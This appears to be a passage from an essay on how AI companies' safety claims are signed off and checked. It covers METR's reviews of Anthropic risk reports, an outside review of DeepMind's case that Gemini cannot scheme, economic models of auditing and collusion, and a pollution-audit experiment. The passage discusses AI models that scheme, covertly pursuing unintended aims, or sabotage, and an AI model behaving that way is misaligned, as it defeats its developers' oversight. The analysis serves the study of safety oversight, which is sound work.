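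Anthropic's usual tests could no longer provide evidence for the first step, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

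Five of the sixteen participants gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

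| Stage | Below 50% | Some other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised the result | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The miscount hardly matters, since fifteen out of sixteen is nearly as good as sixteen. The follow-up matters more, because Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers suggested danger. It would not have contacted an employee who had misread the question in the other direction and ticked "unlikely" while thinking of a much harder threshold. A one-sided check like this can only move the total towards safety. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Asking all sixteen again with a clearer definition would have avoided the problem, and would have taken only eleven more messages.

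Even a unanimous result would not have shown that the chance of the model being able to do the job was very low, because one answer covered every estimate from zero to almost 50%. An employee who saw a 2% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box, so sixteen ticks in that box could reflect an average anywhere in that range. METR recommended an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

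METR also thought the survey's wording might influence the answers. Anthropic had told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and had put the key question in a table whose label referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". An employee who read this would know which answer the company expected, and possibly which answer would mean less work for everyone.

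All of this could happen without bad faith. Somebody wrote a rough questionnaire, followed up on the odd answers and rounded the result in the expected direction. Anthropic itself told METR in correspondence about the person who had never answered. The published report didn't mention this, so an outsider with only that document could not have discovered the mistake.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence in the report didn't establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded largely by its own evaluations after the release and by months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

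The person who signs has to decide before the model has a record of public use, and in February nobody could point to months of uneventful use. METR's later agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time. METR had also relied partly on public use in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

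By May METR had also found a better way to handle corrections. It wrote one review of the February report as received and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain changes, such as admitting that one respondent had never answered directly. METR released both and recommended that readers use the first review. Readers can therefore see both the mistakes and the corrections, whereas in 2025 the only information about the earlier version was a footnote giving the number of issues.

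While Anthropic and METR were still piloting the review process, Anthropic had a general veto over publication and the right to redact sensitive information, but it used neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have noticed if nothing came out. METR has said that in future it wants companies to have only the right to redact.

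### DeepMind's safety case, read from outside

Reviewers with no inside access can still test a safety argument. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) did this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind had argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

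Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that separates a safety case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or credible reasons to doubt a step. The case is good enough when no remaining doubt could change the conclusion. The team read the case separately before discussing it, so that they would not all settle on the first objection raised. They also tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counterbalance authors who presumably hoped to show that it was.

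Many of the reviewers' objections are about what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, and in other work it had said that society should decide what counts. The reviewers needed a definition to assess the claim, so they supplied their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the tools and memory that Google might attach to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Gmail and Android, and an argument that is adequate for the research teams could be far from adequate for the whole company.

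DeepMind also did not explain when its case would expire. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked are useful in a product, so the developer will work to create them. They want DeepMind to state which observations would invalidate the argument.

The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

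DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its support for the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that drew an analogy with employees. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that these were accidents and that its case was about a model with bad intentions, but I don't think this helps much. If a careless person can do that much damage through ordinary channels, a malicious model with the same access would not obviously need exceptional stealth to match it.

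Barrett and colleagues also weighed DeepMind's test results by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that models without a dangerous ability fail a certain test 95% of the time, and models with the ability fail it 80% of the time because the test is hard or unrealistic. A failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely when the ability is absent (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The reviewers considered the real probabilities too subjective to publish, so they graded the evidence in words. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the kinds of task DeepMind had designed, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The two members who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

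DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but there was little contact in between. The reviewers therefore had to work out for themselves how the system might cause harm, what it consisted of and how much rigour the decision called for. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the case quickly on grounds they discovered very early, and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time. They also could not tell whether that analysis existed. DeepMind may have had a full but unpublished list of hazards, in which case some of these findings show only what was missing from its published work.

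It was also unclear whether anyone at DeepMind had relied on this safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether it was exploratory research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision. If it was research, their objections are best read as a list of things to add before anyone signs it. The reviewers did not report rerunning DeepMind's tests, although these were public, so their review is a check on the reasoning and not on the data. They praised DeepMind for an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

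Access seems to determine which errors a reviewer can find. Any patient reader could notice that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, but finding Anthropic's missing survey answer required information outside the published report. An outside review based on public documents is cheap and requires no permission, but it mostly tests one of the four steps in a sign-off, writing the argument, and cannot find errors in the data.

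### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The most recent dispute began when Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both statements can be true, because AI's effect on research speed is a different quantity from the pace of model improvement, and the statements are about different months.

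METR had far better access this time. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

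METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement, which also drew on interviews and other data, was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well it carries over to messier real-world work.

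The index tracks progress from every cause, while Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace was only about AI's contribution. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2. If AI produced 80% of the increase, the rate without it would have risen only to 1.2, so AI multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. It leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which would raise all three figures. METR's numbers therefore neither confirm nor rule out Anthropic's claim.

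Several other figures were in circulation by November, and people can easily mistake one for another.

| Figure | Whose estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 2 | Anthropic, private version of the August report | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, technical document for the model Haiku 5.5 | Growth of index scores against the earlier rate |
| 1.9 | METR | The same, with newer unreleased models included |
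| 1.4 | METR | The same, with models from all developers included |
| More than 2 | Thomas Kwa of METR | Output of an individual researcher |
| About 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own productivity with AI against without it |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.7 and 1.9 figures differ because METR had data on models that Anthropic had not released. Two of those models finished training after July. The last two rows are about people, not the company's progress. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. Doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the company's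 progress, because she may still have to wait for computing power to run her experiments. METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

METR's central figure also depends on choices in the analysis, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternatives. It dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations that METR gave for this drop. One is that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would mean that Anthropic has sped up less than METR's main estimate suggests. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

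The disagreement is limited to July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The August report gives some grounds for this view, at least in its non-public version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below a factor of two and that the company thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

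The private report also gave figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, from which METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and I agree. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so the indicator could not show whether the speed-up was above or below two. The public sentence was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty stated in the private version, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

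By then, Anthropic had published numbers that sounded higher. Mowshowitz recalls that its document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That could still be consistent with "not yet 2".

Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to share its highest-level conclusions. But METR acknowledged, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own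 development?*, that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic also denied a small number of METR's requests for data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument about risk is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors to fear. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so he answers for the policy whose threshold was in dispute. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't obvious how that affected the company's incentives, since investors may welcome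 faster progress and regulators may not.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis would be most useful if it stated clearly whether the July models had crossed the threshold, and by what definition.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements and uncertainty among METR's researchers, and METR changed its mind several times about whether anything would soon slow the acceleration. But Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

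Another METR team reviewed a different section of the August report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its feedback. This review had the least access, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the review with the most access. Such cuts may well be a general problem, because a reviewer who sees more will see more that a company has reasons to keep secret.

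### What METR's agreement is worth, and who is missing

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Each time, it found fault with some of the reasoning or with how Anthropic had described the results. One possible explanation, which favours internal sign-off, is that Anthropic's staff know their models well enough to judge the risk correctly even when they write the argument down badly.

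But these models may not have been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case an employee who signed every report without reading it would have the same record so far. To find out whether the internal assessments are reliable, we would need a case in which the model was too dangerous, and see whether the internal team noticed before the outside reviewers did. The dispute over July is the closest to such a case. The internal team did notice, but expressed its doubt only in the private version.

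Readers can learn little from either explanation about companies that nobody has reviewed. Except for the DeepMind study, these rechecks happened because a company gave the reviewers access. METR's *Featured Research* lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for access to their models. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline a review, or offer only the section of a report it is confident in.

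Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take the choice of sections to review away from the company's managers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway. Such reviews would be worth more if the trust, rather than the company, routinely chose the sections, even with the same reviewers.

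Looking only at companies that invite outside reviewers probably makes internal sign-off look better than it is across the industry. These companies are likely to be more careful than the rest, or at least more confident of what the reviewers will find. If Anthropic, one of the more open companies, had internal miscommunications about its own training and miscounted a survey of sixteen people, the others probably make at least as many mistakes. I am only moderately confident of this, because Anthropic also writes longer and more detailed reports than it has to, which gives it more chances to make errors.

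Outsiders could criticize DeepMind's safety case without an invitation, but only because DeepMind had published it. Barrett and colleagues worry that published criticism like theirs might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future, so they tried to keep it constructive. A company that publishes no safety case currently avoids this kind of criticism.

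## When a signature from an interested party carries information

An employee who signs every safety case without reading it gives readers no information about whether the model is safe, because the employee would have signed either way. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely in every state of the world, and a neutral signal leaves beliefs unchanged. A signature is evidence of safety only if the signer would have been less likely to sign for an unsafe model.

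### What a signature does to the odds

Suppose that 10% of the models that come up for a decision are unsafe and that the signer approves 98% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and the signer approves 882 of them. If the signer also approves 60 of the 100 unsafe models, then 60 of the 942 signed models are unsafe, or about 6.4%. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once the evidence is in, puts the same calculation in one line:

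P(unsafe, given a signature) = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.064

A stricter signer who approves only 10% of unsafe models brings the risk down to about 1.1%.

| Share of unsafe models the signer approves | Risk after a signature | Risk after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 69% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 83% |

Even the lax signer's refusal is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because that signer hardly ever refuses a safe one. A company whose managers can overrule a refusal, as OpenAI's can for releases, risks ignoring the most useful evidence its reviewers produce.

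Outsiders would struggle to tell the lax signer from the strict one. The lax signer approves 94% of all models and the strict one 89%, so it would take hundreds of decisions to distinguish them by counting refusals, and no AI company makes that many major releases.

A second signature helps if the second signer's mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose the second signer also approves 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, including 60% of the unsafe ones that the first signer approved. The remaining risk drops from 6.4% to about 4.0%. But a second signer who relies on the first signer's data and reasoning will approve nearly everything the first one did, and the risk stays close to 6.4%.

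Extra signers can even do harm. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, an additional informed party can leave the reader worse off, because each party may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose more.

### When a false signature doesn't pay

A signer who knows that a statement is false may sign anyway if it pays. A simple condition for deterrence is:

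gain from signing falsely < chance of a check × chance that the check detects the falsehood × penalty

Suppose an employee would get a $200,000 bonus if a launch goes ahead. An outsider checks one in five signed statements at random, and a check exposes a false one half the time, so an employee who signs a false statement has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $2 million, which is more than many employees could pay. If the outsider checked half of all statements and detected 80% of the false ones, the chance would be 40%, and a penalty just above $500,000 would be enough. In theory, better checks can therefore replace penalties that are too large to collect. Field experiments can test whether random checks change behaviour in practice.

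The condition is much harder to meet if a false signature can be discovered only after a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and investigators would always trace it back to the false signature. The penalty for the employee with the $200,000 bonus would then have to exceed $200 million. If the catastrophe would come ten years later and the employee discounts the future by 10% a year, the figure rises to about $520 million. By then the employee may also have left the company or the industry.

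People can't pay more than they have. In this example, an employee with $1 million in savings faces an expected loss of $1,000, no matter how large the official penalty is. Companies have more money but face the same kind of limit. A firm that would go bankrupt after causing $10 billion in damage has no further financial reason to avoid causing $100 billion. The law may also set the penalty too low. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is probably small compared with the value of a major launch.

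Penalties therefore work best for statements that someone can check soon and with little effort, such as an attestation that the team tested the final version of the model, which an auditor could check against the logs within a week. A signer's judgement that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable may never be tested like this, so threatening a fine for getting it wrong has little effect.

### Vague claims and silence

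Much of what a company tells its board or the public carries no penalty and is hard to check. Economists call this cheap talk. It can still be informative, and Farrell and Rabin suspect that most information sharing does not rely on costly signals. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that if the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the speaker will reveal only a broad range that contains the truth.

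Suppose a model's risk score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the board sets precautions to match its best estimate of the score. The safety team knows the score but wants precautions 10 points lighter than the board would choose. If the board believed exact scores, the team would report a score 10 points too low. The board would learn to add 10, the team would subtract more, and soon the board would learn nothing from exact scores.

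In the standard version of the model, the team can credibly say only whether the score is above or below 70. When the board hears "below 70" it estimates 35, and when it hears "above 70" it estimates 85. A team whose true score is 70 wants precautions set at 60, which is equally far from both estimates, so it doesn't care which answer it gives. Teams with lower scores prefer to say "below", and teams with higher scores prefer to say "above", so no team gains by lying. If the team wanted precautions only 2 points lighter than the board did, it could credibly use five categories. If the difference were 25 points or more, the board would learn nothing.

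In 2025 Anthropic concluded that a risk was "very low" but not fully negligible, which is a broad category of this kind. The model gives one reason why even an honest company might be no more precise, but a simpler one is that nobody knew the exact figure. Crawford and Sobel also found, under some further assumptions, that before the speaker learns the facts, both sides prefer the most detailed workable set of categories. A company and its board should therefore agree on how to report results before they have them.

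Outside checking can take decades. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof of the 1982 paper's main theorem 39 years after its publication, though the theorem itself was right.

Readers can learn much more from claims they can verify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by revealing the exact number, even without competitors or repeat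 customers.

This reasoning applies well to Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A reader who followed Grossman would have assumed that the speed-up was just under twofold, which was also Anthropic's private estimate.

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but readers of a risk report often don't know whether the company ran a particular test. Silence might then mean that the result was bad or that the company never ran the test. The company may also have a good security reason to keep quiet, but once readers accept that reason, a company with bad news can use it too.

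Milgrom reached the same result as Grossman for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He pointed out that the result depends on the buyer being able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know". In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm something very similar.

Even truthful data can mislead if readers have time for only part of it. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a model takes 20 safety tests, its results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its developer publishes the best five. Those five scores will average about 86, although the average across all 20 is 50. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. A busy director reading a summary might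 not make that correction, especially if the summary doesn't give the number of tests.

A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes Crawford and Sobel's set-up so that the speaker must first spend resources to investigate. A biased speaker then reports everything she knows but chooses to investigate less. Her signature is honest, so a check for lies would not reveal that she investigated less.

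Choosing an easy test has much the same effect. Suppose a board will approve any model with a risk of 5% or less, and 10% of models are unsafe, as before. The company picks a test that every safe model passes, along with 47% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 models, 947 pass and 47 of those are unsafe, which is just under 5%. The board knows how weak the test is and still approves every model that passes, so nearly half of the unsafe models get through. Having someone other than the company choose the tests would remove this advantage, and publishing the list of tests before the results would stop the company from quietly leaving out bad results.

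Grossman suggests a warranty for goods whose quality buyers cannot check directly. A car buyer can see when the car breaks down, so a seller who promises full compensation for breakdowns has no reason to exaggerate the car's quality. An AI company could not honour such a promise for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. It could promise to pay for smaller events that outsiders can observe, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. This would not cover dangers that produce no small accidents first, and the company might try to blame users for the accidents that did happen.

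### When the reviewer helps the reviewed

So far we have treated the company as a single party, but a reviewer and a manager inside it may have different interests, which is the point of having a reviewer. Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with an owner, an employee who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the employee. If the supervisor finds something embarrassing, the employee can offer a side payment to keep it out of the report.

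Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modeled shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive but never colludes. They found that the best contract may use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random. Auditors are useful in the model only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

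A simplified calculation shows how the random audits help. Suppose a bad report would cost the manager $1 million and the internal auditor has found grounds for one. With no external audits, the manager would pay the auditor up to $1 million to hide it. Now suppose an external audit will expose the truth with probability *x*, in which case the manager loses the $1 million anyway and the auditor loses a career worth $1 million. The manager would then pay at most (1 − *x*) × $1 million, and the auditor would need at least *x* × $1 million to accept. If *x* is above 50%, no bribe satisfies both.

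If the shareholders also pay the internal auditor a $500,000 reward for reporting the problem, the chance of exposure only has to exceed 25%. Occasional external audits can therefore make the internal auditor useful, provided the audits are unpredictable and can uncover what the internal auditor knows, and the internal auditor would lose a lot if caught hiding a problem. The cheap internal auditor can then review every case, while the external auditor reviews only some.

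Harsher punishment for the manager can backfire. If a bad report costs the manager $2 million instead of $1 million, the manager will offer a larger bribe, and without the reward the chance of exposure must now exceed 67%. Kofman and Lawarree find the same effect in their full model, where the shareholders don't want maximum deterrence even if they can impose unlimited punishments. A rule that ends a vice-president's career over one bad safety report would put a lot of pressure on whoever writes the report.

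Inside an AI company, the "bribe" is more likely to be a promotion or a pleasant working life than cash. A reviewer who owns shares that will rise when the model launches needs no bribe. Rewarding honest reporting is expensive too, because owners can't tell which auditors are honest. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) points out that owners must reward both honest and dishonest auditors for refusing bribes.

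A reviewer can also agree in advance not to investigate. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the supervisor takes a payment to stop monitoring. An external auditor then has no hidden finding to discover, so the auditor should also ask what work the reviewer did.

The external audits have to happen. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains that once a contract has led people to reveal the truth, the person paying for a costly audit no longer wants it. Because the audits are random, others would also find it very hard to tell whether the promised number took place. A company that promised to have outside reviewers recheck one in five of its assessments could quietly have them recheck one in ten. A public draw run by someone outside the company would make that harder.

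Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that, without a firm commitment to audit, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be "totally useless", even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff. They take this as a reason for independent external auditing.

More audits are not always better. In the deterrence condition above, doubling the number of checks has the same effect as doubling their accuracy. But Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that the frequency of audits matters only when a colluding auditor can forge evidence, not when the auditor is honest or can only conceal it. An AI company with tamper-proof records may therefore gain more from one thorough review than from several quick ones.

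### Honest signers who are wrong

These models mostly assume that the signer knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. The errors METR found at Anthropic don't fit that assumption well. Staff who misunderstood how the company had trained its models, or who followed up only on the worrying survey answers, could have believed what they reported. People who want a launch to go ahead tend to examine bad news more closely than good news, usually without noticing.

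Penalties for lying have almost no effect on people who sincerely believe what they sign. Suppose the employee with the $200,000 bonus and the 10% chance of being caught faces a $3 million penalty. An employee who knows the statement is false expects to lose $300,000 and should refuse to sign. One who sincerely believes there is only a 2% chance that it is false expects to lose $6,000 and will sign, even if the real chance is 50%.

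A company could also punish honest mistakes, which would give signers a reason to investigate more, but also to refuse whenever they were unsure. If a nervous signer approved only 70% of safe models and still missed 60% of unsafe ones, the chance that a signed model was unsafe would be 8.7%, worse than the 6.4% before. It seems better to punish people for failing to do specific work, such as reading the dissent, than for reaching the wrong conclusion. But a biased signer can do all the work and still be wrong, so someone with different incentives should look at the evidence too.

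The signer also needs to know enough to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an insider approves 98% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, while an independent outsider with poor access approves 90% and 70%. If a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before anyone signs, the insider's signature lowers that chance to 3.3%, and the outsider's lowers it only to 8.0%. A reader who could have only one signature should choose the insider's, despite the insider's bias. If their errors are independent, both signatures together lower the chance to about 2.6%, so the outsider's signature still adds some information.

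However, the insider's error rate may change with the stakes. Someone who catches 70% of unsafe models in an ordinary month might catch far fewer when the company is about to sell shares or a competitor has just launched. An outsider with no stake in the launch also makes mistakes, but has much less reason to make more of them at those times.

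## What experiments and records show about checkers who depend on the checked

An outside checker still depends on a company if the company chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, India, researchers measured how much this matters by changing who hired the pollution auditors at about half of a group of factories and keeping the old arrangement at the rest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has required many of its high-polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants chose their own auditors and paid them directly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Auditors visited a plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator.

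The rules required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors evidently didn't take all the samples they reported.

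The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. It put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

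Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The repeat measurements showed how far the auditors' reports differed from the real pollution under each system.

| Share of pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
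| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, about a third of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit were really above it (28.8 ÷ 84.5). Under the new system, the figure was about 8% (5.4 ÷ 66.9). Both calculations assume that auditors never reported a reading as above the limit when it was within it.

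Auditors tended to put the false readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. The practice continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

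In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring better auditors. The firms' training and professional duties were the same at both kinds of plant, so the terms of the work probably explain most of the difference.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this drop, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where they expected the regulator to act. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant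 exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

Because the researchers introduced the first three changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. A plant can still pay a randomly assigned auditor for a favourable report if nobody repeats the measurements, much as the manager does in Kofman and Lawarree's model of collusion. And if plants choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business even when somebody repeats the measurements.

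Only the pay for accuracy began later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the turn of the year might explain the rise. They also found tentative evidence that repeat measurements improved accuracy by themselves, because auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

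Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that prevents both auditors and regulators from choosing who audits whom. The experiment lasted only two years, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

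### Bias that accuracy pay did not remove

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their readings were false, but a safety reviewer at an AI company is more likely to believe what she signs.

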